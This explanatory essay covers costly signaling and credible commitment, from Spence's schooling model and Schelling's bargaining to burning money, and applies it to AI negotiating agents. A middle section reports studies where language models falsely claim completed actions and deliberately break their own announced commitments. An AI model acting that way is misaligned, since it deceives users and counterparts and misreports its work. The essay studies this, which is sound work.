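# Costly signals that separate genuine from counterfeit commitment

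## How a cost can expose a false commitment

In economics and game theory, a costly signal is an act that reveals something about whoever performs it, because a different sort of person would not have found it worthwhile. A university degree is the textbook example. Biologists use the same idea to explain a stag's antlers, and international relations scholars use it to explain why a government might mobilise troops before it negotiates. In each case, one party knows something about itself that the other wants to know, and has a motive to misstate it.

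Genuine threats and promises are hard to tell from false ones. A company that vows to go to court over a contract will sound equally determined whether or not it means to go. The other side wants to know whether the vow is a commitment, meaning a restriction on an agent's later choices that holds even when the agent would then prefer to break it. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a state, or an AI system acting for one of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a study of what may go wrong when many AI systems deal with one another, defines an agent as committed when going back on its word would be impossible or would cost it a good deal. The commitment is credible when others believe the agent will follow through.

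An agent can be committed without being credible, for instance if it binds itself where nobody can see. An agent can also be believed when it isn't committed. An impostor makes a counterfeit commitment by claiming to be bound or resolved when it will back down if challenged.

### "I would rather fight" and "I can no longer yield"

People who say they will not give way may mean that they would rather fight than yield, or that they can no longer yield. The first is a claim about preferences. If it is true, the agent has resolve and needs no outside restriction to make it carry out the threat. The second is a claim about circumstances. If it is true, the agent is bound, because it has lost the option of backing down or attached too heavy a penalty to it, and its original preferences no longer matter. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver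 who would truly rather crash than be humiliated is resolved. In a stock example that appears in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a driver detaches the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. That driver is bound, but may still be terrified of crashing.

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, where the seller knows both figures. The buyer can announce a firm resolve not to pay more than $16,000. Schelling points out that "bluff" is a poor word for this announcement, because the buyer may sincerely feel resolved, convinced that the seller will give in first, and have no idea what to do if the seller does not. So a commitment is counterfeit if the agent would abandon it when challenged, even if the agent was sincere beforehand.

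Schelling proposed that the buyer make the claim true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. The buyer still values the house at $20,000, but at any price above $16,000 the gain from buying is less than $4,000, so the forfeit makes it better to walk away. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. If the seller doesn't see it, the buyer has given up flexibility for no benefit, which is why Schelling insisted that the commitment be visible to the other side.

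The two claims need different evidence. Binding rests on an arrangement, so an observer can ask to see the bet, its terms, and the third party who holds the money. Schelling remarked that true things are easier to prove than false ones. A healthy person, for example, can call on a reputable doctor, and a firm can open its audited books. Resolve leaves no such paperwork, so an observer has to infer it from conduct, particularly from what the agent has been willing to give up.

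### Schooling as a signal

The standard tool for that inference is a signaling game. One player, the sender, has a hidden characteristic called its type and chooses an act. The other player, the receiver, sees the act but not the type, and then responds. Two kinds of stable outcome, or equilibrium, matter most. In a separating equilibrium, different types choose different acts, so the receiver can infer the type from the act. In a pooling equilibrium, all types choose the same act, so the receiver learns nothing from it.

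The best-known model of this kind, from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), is about hiring. An employer faces two groups of workers and cannot tell them apart. Workers in the weaker group produce 1 unit of value, and workers in the stronger group produce 2. Anyone may buy any amount of education. An amount *y* costs a weaker worker *y* and a stronger worker half as much, counting effort and tedium as well as money. Education does not affect productivity in the model, so any effect it has on wages must come from what the employer infers from it.

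Suppose an employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education belongs to the stronger group, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Workers will then choose either no education or exactly 1.5 units, because any other amount adds cost without raising the wage. A weaker worker would spend 1.5 on the schooling and keep 0.5 of the higher wage, so that worker takes the wage of 1 without schooling. A stronger worker spends only 0.75 on the same schooling and keeps 1.25, so that worker enrols. The employer later finds that the educated recruits produce 2 and the others 1, which confirms the belief, and the pattern repeats with the next applicants.

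Two conditions hold this outcome together, and they carry over to any signal:

- The act must cost the low type more than the low type gains by passing for the high type. Here the gain is 1, the difference between the wages, and the cost is *y*, so the employer's threshold has to be above 1.
- The act must cost the high type less than the high type gains by being recognised. Here the gain is again 1 and the cost is half of *y*, so the threshold has to be below 2.

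Any threshold between 1 and 2 will do. One set at 1.9 sorts the workers no better than one set at 1.1, and the stronger workers simply pay more to get over it. They may even wish the whole practice away. If the two groups are equally large and nobody buys education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5, which beats the 1.25 that a stronger worker clears in the example above. (When strong workers are scarce enough the average falls, and being told apart becomes worth the price.)

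An expensive act can carry no information, as Spence's model shows. If weak and strong workers are equally numerous, the employer might treat anyone with less than 0.4 units of education as weak and everyone else as a random draw, worth 1.5. After the cost of buying 0.4 units, a weak worker nets 1.1 and a strong one 1.3, which are both more than the wage of 1 they would get without the education. So everyone buys it, and the employer learns nothing. A ritual can likewise be costly, universal and stable for years while carrying no information, because impostors can bear the cost too.

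### The contract dispute

The same reasoning applies to a threat. Suppose agents A and B dispute a contract, with a prize at stake. If B yields, A takes the prize. If B challenges, A must either back down and get nothing or fight, which costs A 60 and wins the prize half the time. A resolute A values the prize at 200, so a fight is worth 100 less 60, or 40, and it will fight if challenged. An irresolute A values the prize at only 100, so a fight is worth 50 less 60, or −10. An irresolute A that announces it will fight is an impostor, because it would back down if challenged.

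B does not know which type it faces. Assume that B challenges 20% of the time when it believes A will fight, since it may sometimes have a case strong enough to risk it, and always challenges when it does not believe A. If B believes a resolute agent, the agent takes the whole prize 80% of the time and fights the rest, for an average payoff of 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 40 = 168. If B does not believe it, the agent always has to fight and gets 40. An impostor that B believes takes the prize 80% of the time and folds the rest, for an average payoff of 0.8 × 100 = 80. If B does not believe it, the impostor gets nothing.

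| | Resolute agent | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 200 | 100 |
| Payoff when B challenges | 40 (fights) | 0 (backs down) |
| Expected payoff if B believes A | 168 | 80 |
| Expected payoff if B does not believe A | 40 | 0 |
| Worth of being believed | 128 | 80 |

The bottom row determines which acts A can use to prove its commitment. An act exposes the impostor if it costs the impostor more than 80, and a resolute agent will perform it if it costs that agent less than 128. An honest signal must meet both conditions. If every available act costs both types 50 or both types 150, no honest signal exists, because the impostor would accept a cost of 50 and even the resolute agent would refuse a cost of 150. Spence made the same point about education available only in amounts of one or three units.

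In Spence's hiring model, both groups stood to gain the same amount, 1, from a good impression, so schooling could separate them only because it cost them different amounts. Here the resolute agent has more to gain because it values the prize more, so an act that costs both types the same can separate them if that cost is between 80 and 128. That range is wide because of the assumed values, and it would be very narrow if an impostor valued the prize almost as much as the resolute agent does.

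The cost needed to expose an impostor also rises with how often B gives way to a believable opponent. The difference between taking the prize unopposed and facing a challenge is 160 for the resolute agent and 100 for the impostor, and in the table being believed is worth 80% of that difference. An act that costs 90 therefore exposes an impostor, who would gain only 80 by being believed. If B never challenged a believable opponent, the impostor would gain the full 100, and the same act would be worth faking.

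Without a costly signal, the resolute agent is the one that suffers. Announcing "I will fight" is free, so both types do it and B learns nothing from it. If B is sceptical by default, the resolute agent gets 40 instead of the 168 it could have had, and the two sides have fights that a trustworthy announcement would mostly have prevented. The resolute agent's remedy may be to spend money at the outset that it can't recover, or to accept a penalty that falls due only if it backs down. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) calls these sinking costs and tying hands.

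An irresolute agent could also do what Schelling's buyer did and really bind itself, in this case to fight. If B believes it, the agent takes the prize 80% of the time and is dragged into a losing fight the other 20%, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78. If B does not believe it, every dispute ends in that fight, for a payoff of −10. The impostor gets 80 if B believes it and 0 if B does not, so faking is better than binding by 2 in the first case and by 10 in the second. An agent that can imitate binding perfectly therefore has no reason to bind itself, and if B works this out, it has no reason to believe either the imitation or the real thing.

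### Why AI agents would want to bind themselves, and how cheaply they can pretend

That last problem is most serious for software. AI agents that negotiate, trade or schedule for someone benefit from believable commitments for the usual reasons. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, expects such commitments both to stabilise mutually beneficial agreements and to make threats more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that an AI system might commit to erasing private information after using it, which a human cannot reliably do, and that the same technique would help a ransomware gang whose victims doubt that payment will restore their files. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises the prospect of an "arms race" among rival assistants, because an assistant that can commit credibly is more likely to get its way for its user, possibly at other people's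 expense.

The outward signs of a binding commitment are mostly text. A model can write that a deposit has gone into escrow just as easily when there is no deposit, and the statement can be false without anyone intending fraud. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 293 requests such as "remind me tomorrow" to four small models whose parameters anyone can download. When the models had no tools and no information about their own setup, 37.2% of replies promised something the system could not do, and another 8.7% reported an action that had never happened ("Done! I've set a reminder"). OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol made no such false report in 5,860 replies, though it also judged its own answers. These were mistakes by weak models with nothing to gain, and better models seem largely to have stopped making them, but a better model can still make a false report on purpose.

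In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models in one-round games with known payoffs. Each player's intended move had been announced publicly, and only the payoffs discouraged a change of mind. The models departed from the announced move in about 56.6% of scenarios. However, the experimenters had assigned those announcements, and dropping a promise that someone else wrote for you is milder than breaking your own. In a follow-up by several of the same researchers, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models each wrote a private plan, made their own public announcement, and then moved, over ten rounds. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan.

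Every model's honesty varied with the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on its least diligent member, but broke 61.9% of them in a game where one player must bear a cost for the rest. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of broken announcements ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games. Newer models may well score differently, but this variation is a reason not to treat good conduct in one setting as evidence of good conduct in another, where the temptation is different.

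In the same experiment, one Llama agent played a game about splitting a restaurant bill with four agents running GPT-5.2. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned 0.82 a round compared with their 2.37, and the gap did not close over ten rounds. Schelling imagined a country in which "cross my heart" is absolutely binding, but only for the part of the population that belongs to a cult. He was interested in the advantage that members gain from being able to commit. Llama was in the position of someone who believes the oath when nonmembers swear it.

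A human negotiator who lies this way eventually gets a reputation for it. That check is weak for an agent that its deployer can create, run from anywhere and delete at will, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists this among the reasons such agents may earn little trust by default. Spence's job seekers similarly entered the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest reporting, and in his model the cost of the signal took the place of that reputation.

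## Pricing the signal at what it costs an AI impostor

Suppose that B, in the contract dispute, asks A to show its determination by sending a full legal brief, and that writing one would take a person 90 worth of work. An impostor gains only 80 if B believes it, so it would not send one. A resolute agent gains 128 and would. But if A is an AI system that can write an equally good brief for 5, an impostor that sends one and deceives B is 75 better off. Every impostor therefore sends a brief, as does every resolute agent, and B learns as little as Spence's employer did when everyone got the same 0.4 units of schooling.

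B should have priced the brief at the least an impostor could spend on something B cannot tell from the real thing, not at what it costs an honest person. The impostor might write the brief, hire a writer, reuse an old one or ask a machine. In the example, the cheapest of these forgeries has to cost more than 80. The resolute agent's own spending matters only for the other condition, that it can send the signal for less than 128.

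A forgery can be cheaper than it looks, because an impostor can reuse its tools. Forging software that costs 400 to build isn't worth building for a single dispute, but an impostor with ten disputes spends only 40 on each. Detection makes forgery less profitable. If B gives no credit to the forged briefs it recognises, forging at 5 apiece remains profitable until B catches about 94% of them. At that rate one brief in sixteen gets through, so the average gain per forgery is a sixteenth of 80, or 5. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites a field experiment at a UK university in which examiners missed 94% of the exam answers that AI had written.

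### Cover letters before and after language models

Written job applications are the best-measured case of a signal that suddenly became easy to forge. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Its data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

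A language model graded how well each proposal fitted its job, using nine questions. Five asked whether the writer had engaged with that particular job, for instance by showing an understanding of the task's goal, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker scored zero on the five job-specific questions. In a check on a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

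Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a $25.67 price cut, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Galdin and Silbert also timed workers from the first click on the job post to the submission, which took about a minute and a half on average. The same worker's proposals scored higher when they took longer, and workers who had taken longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A signal can evidently be informative even if it takes little time or effort, as long as it is harder to send for the people it is meant to keep out.

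In April 2023 the website gave its paying subscribers a button that wrote proposals for them. These proposals scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. On jobs posted after March 2024, the value of a better-tailored proposal had dropped to $14.85. Among proposals written with the button, those that took more time tended to score lower. The scores also no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Time spent still did, but employers could not see it. They had relied on the proposal as evidence of effort, and it was no longer reliable evidence. Scores varied more than before, so the problem was not that all proposals now looked alike.

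The drop to $14.85 leaves more than half of the original value, and other things changed in those years, including the number of applications per job, which doubled. To isolate the loss of the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and removed written proposals entirely, a more extreme change than the real market had seen by mid-2024. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out once competition depended on price, and visible facts such as a worker's country and reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

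In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the same button in two job categories, internet marketing and PHP (a programming language). They used five million cover letters and a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in wording between letter and job post. The correlation between tailoring and a callback from the employer fell by 51%, and the correlation with a job offer fell by 79%, even though workers had used the button for only 17% of the letters. Employers could not tell which letters those were, so this minority was enough to devalue the rest. Employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews instead, which favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, which is compatible with the simulation, where the number of hires barely changes and the harm is in who gets hired.

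### When AI helps the stronger sender more

The button narrowed the gap between applicants. In Cui and colleagues' data, the best writers gained 27% less from it than the weakest did. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) argues that whether a signal survives depends on who gains more from AI. In its model, the quality of a pitch depends on effort, expertise, a boost from AI that varies from person to person, and chance. If the boost goes mainly to non-experts, their pitches catch up and the reader can no longer tell them from experts. If it goes overwhelmingly to experts, the gap widens and the reader can tell them apart more easily than before. An interview with Benzell and Fradkin, for a podcast episode of the same title, uses the example of a tribe that admits anyone who has killed a lion. The test stops working once everyone has a gun, but it would still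 work with a weapon that only good hunters could use.

In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues tested how ChatGPT affects judgments of expertise. They had 343 people write pitches in a field they knew and in one they did not, first alone and then with ChatGPT available. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged how likely each writer was to be an expert. With ChatGPT, screening errors rose by 4% to 9% on most of the study's measures, although the plain average of the squared errors hardly changed. The judges allowed for ChatGPT's help. They rated the pitches higher with it, but they put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT, and they offered 6% to 9% more for a costlier check, such as a background investigation. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and there is some evidence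 that it made the judges more accurate.

The legal brief could go the same way. A company that has really prepared for court has documents and witnesses, and an AI system might turn them into a brief at a cost of 5. An impostor with nothing prepared would have to invent evidence that survives B's checking, which might still cost it 90. AI would then improve the signal, because it would lower the cost only for the resolute agent. So before relying on a signal, B should ask what the honest sender already has that the impostor would have to make up.

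### Why honest senders end up producing more

If nothing of that kind is available, B can ask for more briefs. At 5 a brief, an impostor would have to spend 85 on 17 briefs, more than the 80 it stands to gain. The resolute agent can use the same tool and also spend 85, well below 128. That is about what it spent when one brief cost 90, but it now has to produce 17. A resolute person who writes by hand would have to spend 1,530 and would drop out. B also has to keep track of the price, because if briefs fall to 1 each, an impostor can send 17 for 17, and the requirement no longer screens out impostors.

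AI can also raise the honest sender's total cost, as Vaccari (2026) shows in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*. As in Spence's model, weak and strong applicants gain equally from being taken for strong and differ only in their costs. Suppose the gain is 80 and, without AI, each page of an application costs a weak applicant 10 and a strong one 8. The strong applicant has to submit 8 pages, the number at which copying would cost a weak applicant the whole gain, for a total cost of 64. If AI lowers the cost per page to 2 for the weak applicant and 1.9 for the strong one, deterring the copy takes 40 pages, which cost the strong applicant 76. The strong applicant is worse off even though each page costs much less, because AI has nearly closed the gap between the two applicants' costs per page.

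Vaccari also lets applicants use evidence that AI cannot produce for them, such as a supervised work trial, where the strong applicant's advantage is greatest. Suppose an hour of the trial costs a weak applicant 10 and a strong one 2, and that a total cost of 80 is needed to deter a weak applicant from copying a strong one. If the employer can offer four hours, the trial accounts for 40 of the 80, and 20 written pages account for the rest. The strong applicant's cost is then 8 for the trial and 38 for the pages, or 46 in total, compared with 76 for written pages alone. With eight hours of trial, no pages are needed and the strong applicant's cost falls to 16. Strong applicants therefore use the supervised trial first, up to what the employer can offer, and make up any remainder with written work.

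Under some prices, weak and strong applicants keep submitting the same thing. AI assistants often charge a membership fee, and a weak applicant finds it worth paying at a lower standard of work because the assistant saves them more effort. Past that standard, the weak applicant can add polish with less effort than a strong one who still writes by hand, so a small improvement isn't good evidence of strength. A strong applicant would have to go far beyond the common standard to stand out, and nobody does so if the recognition isn't worth it. This pooling happens only when the trial hours have run out, because a spare hour would give strong applicants an easy way to distinguish themselves.

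In Vaccari's analysis of pricing, an AI company may find it profitable to charge less for usage than it spends on computing, or nothing at all, and recover the money through membership fees. The cost of running the model therefore doesn't set a minimum price for a forgery, and an impostor that already has a membership may pay almost nothing for one more.

In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and every worker can use it equally well. When weaker workers buy it, stronger ones must submit more to stand out, so the strongest work harder than they did before AI existed, unless AI is very cheap. As its price approaches zero, the amount submitted grows without limit. If the output has no use except as a signal, as with coursework, each worker ends up no better off than the weakest.

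### From ability to commitment

All of this work on applicants concerns ability, and none of it tests whether somebody will carry out a threat, so its percentages do not carry over to threats. The rule about the cheapest forgery still applies, since it depends only on what the forger spends and gains, and so does the preference for evidence that AI cannot supply. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models skill at inflating an application as unrelated to the applicant's quality. An agent's skill at producing convincing proof is likewise no sign of resolve, and an impressive proof may show only that the agent has good tools.

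The dispute is easier than hiring in one respect. Once AI makes written work cost weak and strong applicants the same, no amount of it can separate them. In the dispute, the resolute agent has more to gain than the impostor, so B can still tell them apart by the number of briefs. After paying for 17 briefs, the resolute agent keeps 83, about twice the 40 it gets when B does not believe it.

The dispute is harder than hiring in another respect, because B gets less feedback. A Freelancer employer who hires the wrong person finds out within days, and employers began to discount polished proposals within months of ChatGPT's release. But if B yields to a threat, it never learns whether A would have fought. In the example, B challenges a believable opponent only 20% of the time, so B would be slow to learn that forgeries have become easy to make.

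Unlike an applicant, who can't become able by deciding to, an irresolute agent can really bind itself. If B believes it, binding is worth only 2 less to the agent than a successful fake. So if forging the proof costs over 2 more than getting it honestly, an irresolute agent that expects B to believe the proof does better to bind itself. A proof of binding can therefore be credible even when forging it costs far less than 80, whereas a proof of resolve cannot. For an AI agent, however, forging often costs less than binding, because a real deposit takes money and a willing escrow holder, and a fake receipt takes one line of text.

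Commitment itself has been studied less. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) finds that when only one party knows how tempted it will be to break a contract, its offers do not reveal that temptation, and it does no better than if everyone knew it was the least committed type.

### Who pays for the signal

Spence's workers and Vaccari's applicants bear the cost of their own signals, but an AI agent may not. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes the user as a principal who delegates a task to an AI agent. Under this arrangement, the AI can choose an expensive act that the user pays for. An act is costly to an agent only if it sets back something the agent is trying to achieve.

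Suppose an AI negotiator spends 90 of its client's money on a show of determination. If it cares only about winning the dispute, it loses nothing it values. If it values the money at a tenth of face value, it loses the equivalent of 9. The expense would deter an impostor that stands to gain 80 only if the impostor valued its client's money at about 89% of face value or more.

Raising the price can then make the signal less reliable. Suppose B demands an expense of 140. A resolute agent that treats its client's money as its own will refuse, because being believed is worth only 128 to it. A careless impostor that counts the money at a tenth of its value will pay, because the expense costs it only 14. B would then see the act only from impostors, so trusting large sums more would make it wrong more often.

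Whether the client's money is the right thing to look at depends on who decides to fight. If the client decides, and knowingly approved the expense, the 90 is evidence about the client even though the agent is indifferent to it. If the agent decides on its own, the expense has to be a loss by the agent's own standards. A client who approved a general budget months ago and doesn't know this dispute exists has shown nothing about it.

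Giving up something the agent doesn't value is uninformative. When a person stakes their career or health, an observer can estimate the sacrifice by imagining making it, since nearly everyone wants those things. That estimate may be badly wrong for software. An agent might offer to erase its memory of the negotiation, or to accept a shutdown if it backs down. Either would be terrible for a human but may not matter to the agent. The same doubt applies to burning computing power, waiting a long time, or losing a name the agent can replace.

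If B asked A to prove itself by giving up half of the prize in advance, the demand would not separate a resolute agent from an impostor, even though the agent surely wants the prize. An impostor would agree, because 80% of the time it would still get half of the prize, worth 50 to it, and it gets nothing if B does not believe it. A resolute agent would now be fighting for only half of the prize, worth 100 to it. A fight would be worth 50 less 60, or −10, so the agent would become irresolute.

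A better signal uses up something the agent needs for its other work. If an agent has 300 to spend on ten disputes and its client will not add more, spending 90 on one dispute leaves 210 for the other nine. That is a loss to an agent that wants to win them, even though the money was never its own. If the client refills the account whenever it runs low, the agent loses nothing by spending the 90.

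## Spending that cannot be recovered

The most direct way for an agent to take a loss is to destroy money in front of its opponent. Economists call this burning money, and it is the simplest case of what Fearon calls sinking costs. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, defines it as a cost that does not vary with the sender's type, unlike schooling in Spence's model, which is easier for more productive workers. Burning money can therefore reveal something about the sender's type only if some types have more to gain than others from what the opponent believes.

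### Burning money to show resolve

The contract dispute meets that requirement, since B's belief is worth 128 to a resolute agent and only 80 to an impostor. Burning any sum between 80 and 128 will separate a resolute agent from an impostor, and A will want to burn as little above 80 as B will accept. A resolute agent keeps 87 after burning 81 but only 41 after burning 127, which is 1 more than it would keep if it burned nothing and B remained sceptical.

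B can pick a sum in that range without knowing what the prize is worth to A, which A has an incentive to lie about. An agent that values the prize at *v* gets half of *v* less 60 from a fight, so it will fight only if *v* is above 120. For an agent below that line, B's belief is worth 80% of *v*, which is always under 96. For an agent above the line, B's belief is worth 80% of the difference between taking the prize and fighting for it, or 0.4*v* + 48, which is always over 96. Every agent that would fight is therefore willing to burn 96, and no agent that would back down is.

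The 96 is 0.8 × 60 ÷ 0.5, where 0.8 is how often B yields to a believable opponent, 60 is the cost of a fight, and 0.5 is A's chance of winning. B knows how often it yields and can estimate the other two. The cost of a fight is the figure most likely to be wrong for an AI agent, which may be able to prepare a court case for much less than a human legal team. If a fight costs A only 30, burning 48 would be enough. If B still insisted on 96, it would dismiss every agent that values the prize at between 60 and 180, although all of them would fight.

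Burning money can also leave A with too little to fight. If A has 150 to spend and burns 96, it has 54 left and can't pay for a fight that costs 60, however resolute it is. B should consider how much A has left as well as how much it burned.

### Why burning cannot show a binding

An irresolute agent might really bind itself to fight, but in a way that B cannot see. If B believes it, the agent expects 78, as before. But an impostor would burn any sum below 80 to be believed, so the agent would have to burn at least 80 to convince B. That would leave it with at most −2, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to bind itself, and B has no reason to treat a burned sum as proof of a binding.

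The bound agent also loses with other numbers. Let *v* be the value of the prize to the agent, *p* the share of cases in which B yields to a believable opponent, and *d* the amount by which fighting is worse for the agent than backing down (10 in the example). If B believes an impostor, the impostor expects *pv*. If B believes a bound agent, the agent expects *pv* − (1 − *p*)*d*, because it has to go through with the fights that the impostor avoids. Keeping impostors out requires burning at least *pv*, which leaves the bound agent with at most −(1 − *p*)*d*. This is a loss whenever B sometimes challenges and the agent would rather back down than fight. An agent that would rather fight doesn't need a binding. Even if B yielded 99% of the time, the bound agent in the example would lose at least 0.1.

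Burning money can't prove that an agent has bound itself, because an agent that falsely claims to be bound has the same resources and values the prize equally. Spence's strong and weak workers differed before either enrolled, as do a resolute agent and an impostor. Here the honest agent and the liar differ only by one decision, which B can't observe and which leaves the honest agent slightly worse off. Any sum large enough to deter the liar would therefore deter the honest agent too. The same problem applies to every act that costs the same whether or not the agent is bound, since proof of a binding has to cost more to forge than to get honestly.

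An exception is an agent that was already bound when the dispute began, perhaps because an old agreement with an insurer obliges it to litigate or because its developer wrote a rule against concessions for some unrelated purpose. If this agent does nothing, B won't believe it and will challenge, and the agent will have to fight for a payoff of −10 rather than 0. B's belief would raise that payoff to 78, so the agent would burn up to 88 to be believed. Burning between 80 and 88 would therefore distinguish it from an impostor and leave it with a payoff between −2 and −10, which is still a loss but a smaller one.

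That range is only 8 wide, and B would have to know A's valuation fairly well to hit it. The all-purpose figure of 96 would shut this agent out. The exception also disappears if the developer wrote the rule to win disputes like this one, because the developer then chose the binding, and the developer's own calculation again comes out at −2.

### Does the waste itself make a signal honest?

For a long time, the best-known view in biology was that signals have to be wasteful to be reliable. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace the idea to the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who tried to explain in 1975 why males of some species carry ornaments that seem to endanger them. Zahavi proposed that the danger lets a male demonstrate his quality to females who could not otherwise be sure of it. He later maintained that every kind of animal signal has to be wasteful to be reliable. Other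 biologists were sceptical, partly because natural selection is supposed to remove waste.

Opinion turned when Grafen (1990) published a mathematical proof in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. In the model, females cannot see a male's quality and judge it from how much he chooses to advertise. Grafen assumed that advertising lowers a male's fitness, that a better opinion among females raises it, and that the fitness lost by advertising a little more, relative to the fitness gained from a slightly better opinion, is smaller for better males. Under these conditions there is a stable outcome in which better males advertise more and females judge them correctly.

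Grafen also proved the converse, that stable signals of this kind must have those properties. Females would ignore uninformative advertising, so at a stable outcome it must be reliable. Any male could improve his standing by advertising a little more, so if he doesn't, the extra must cost him at least as much as he would gain. Since better males do advertise more, the extra must cost them less relative to what they gain. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that a signal could not work if it were free, or if it cost good and bad males the same.

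The last remark does not rule out burning money, because Grafen's actual condition compares costs with benefits. A sender with more to gain, such as the resolute agent, can meet it just as well as one with lower costs.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest senders need not waste anything, because the cost of false signals that nobody sends can keep them honest. In their simplest case, claiming any quality up to one's true quality is free and claiming more is fatal, so everybody tells the truth at no cost. They then proved that a smooth cost function works almost as well. At a sender's true quality, exaggerating slightly must cost as much as it gains, but this condition does not fix the cost of lower claims. An honest sender's total cost can therefore be as close to zero as one likes, provided that the cost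 climbs steeply just above the truth.

Lachmann and colleagues use the example of the male sparrow's black bib, a fairly reliable (though disputed) sign of fighting ability that takes very few resources to grow. Other sparrows attack birds whose bibs overstate their strength, which they can check by coming closer or, at worst, by starting a fight. A drawback is that rivals will also attack an honest bird if they misread its bib. Lachmann and colleagues expect signals to take few resources where receivers can check and punish, or where the two sides want the same thing, and to be costly elsewhere.

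Penn and Számadó go further and argue that Grafen's proof never supported Zahavi. In the model, each male invests the amount that is best for him, which is the opposite of waste, and a weak male does not exaggerate because extra advertising would harm him more than it helped. In their view, Grafen showed that certain honest signals are costly and then inferred that their cost makes them honest, which does not follow. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) adds that deception should be expected whenever honest and dishonest senders face the same trade-off.

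The critics are right about the logic, and the dispute supports them, since the resolute agent burns 80 only because it takes that much to make lying unprofitable. But the cost of burning money has no steep part to deter liars, because burning 80 costs honest and dishonest agents the same. Lachmann and colleagues accept that signals will be expensive where the cost can't take the right shape. If B could catch and penalize impostors, honest agents would not need to burn anything, but they do need to when B has only the burned sum to go on.

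### When the option to burn is enough

So far, burning money has revealed a fact about A. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) asked in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* whether it could also reveal what a player is about to do, in a game where both players know all the payoffs and neither has a hidden type.

Two firms must choose between technical standards X and Y at the same time. (The paper gives only the payoffs.) The first firm prefers X and the second prefers Y, but each would rather use the same standard as the other than a different one.

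| | Second firm chooses X | Second firm chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| First firm chooses X | 5 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| First firm chooses Y | 0 and 0 | 1 and 5 |

Either match is stable, and the payoffs alone do not settle which one the firms will reach. Now give the first firm the option of burning 2 beforehand, in public. The second firm can reason as follows:

1. If the first firm burns 2 and then chooses Y, it ends up with 1 − 2 = −1 at best. It would have had at least 0 by choosing Y without burning anything. So a firm that burns the money must be planning to choose X.
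2. The best reply to X is X. The first firm can therefore burn 2, choose X and end up with 5 − 2 = 3.
3. If the first firm does not burn the money and chooses Y, it gets 1 at best. It has passed up a sure 3, which would be foolish unless it expected to do better. So a firm that does not burn the money must be planning to choose X as well.
4. The second firm chooses X in either case. The first firm gets 5 and burns nothing.

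Game theorists call this forward induction, which means inferring what a player intends to do from what that player has already given up or declined. Ben-Porath and Dekel proved that it works in any finite game where one player can burn money and has a single favourite outcome, as long as the other player's action in that outcome is their strict best reply.

The player also has to be able to burn money in small enough steps. Suppose that both firms get 90 if they match on X, 72 if they match on Y, and nothing otherwise. The first firm can secure an average of 40 whatever the second does, by choosing at random in the right proportions. Burning money therefore rules out Y only if it would leave the firm with less than 40 after a match on Y, which means burning more than 32. A firm that burned that much and matched on X would have less than 58 left, when it might have got 72 from Y without burning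 anything, so the third step of the argument fails. If the firm could also burn a range of smaller sums, each step would support the next and the argument would hold.

The result depends on the assumption that the second firm cannot respond. Ben-Porath and Dekel illustrate this with a variant in which the first firm may either take a sure 2 and leave, or give up the 2 and play the game in the table. Giving up the 2 makes sense only if the firm expects 5, so staying shows that it will choose X. But suppose the second firm can burn 2 after it sees the first firm stay. Burning the money and choosing X would leave it with −1 at best, so burning the money would show that it will choose Y. That would earn it 3, which is better than the 1 it gets from X. By the same logic as before, it can get Y without burning the money. The first firm foresees that staying will earn it only 1, so it takes the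 2 and leaves. When both firms can burn money in turn, the one that can do so last has the advantage.

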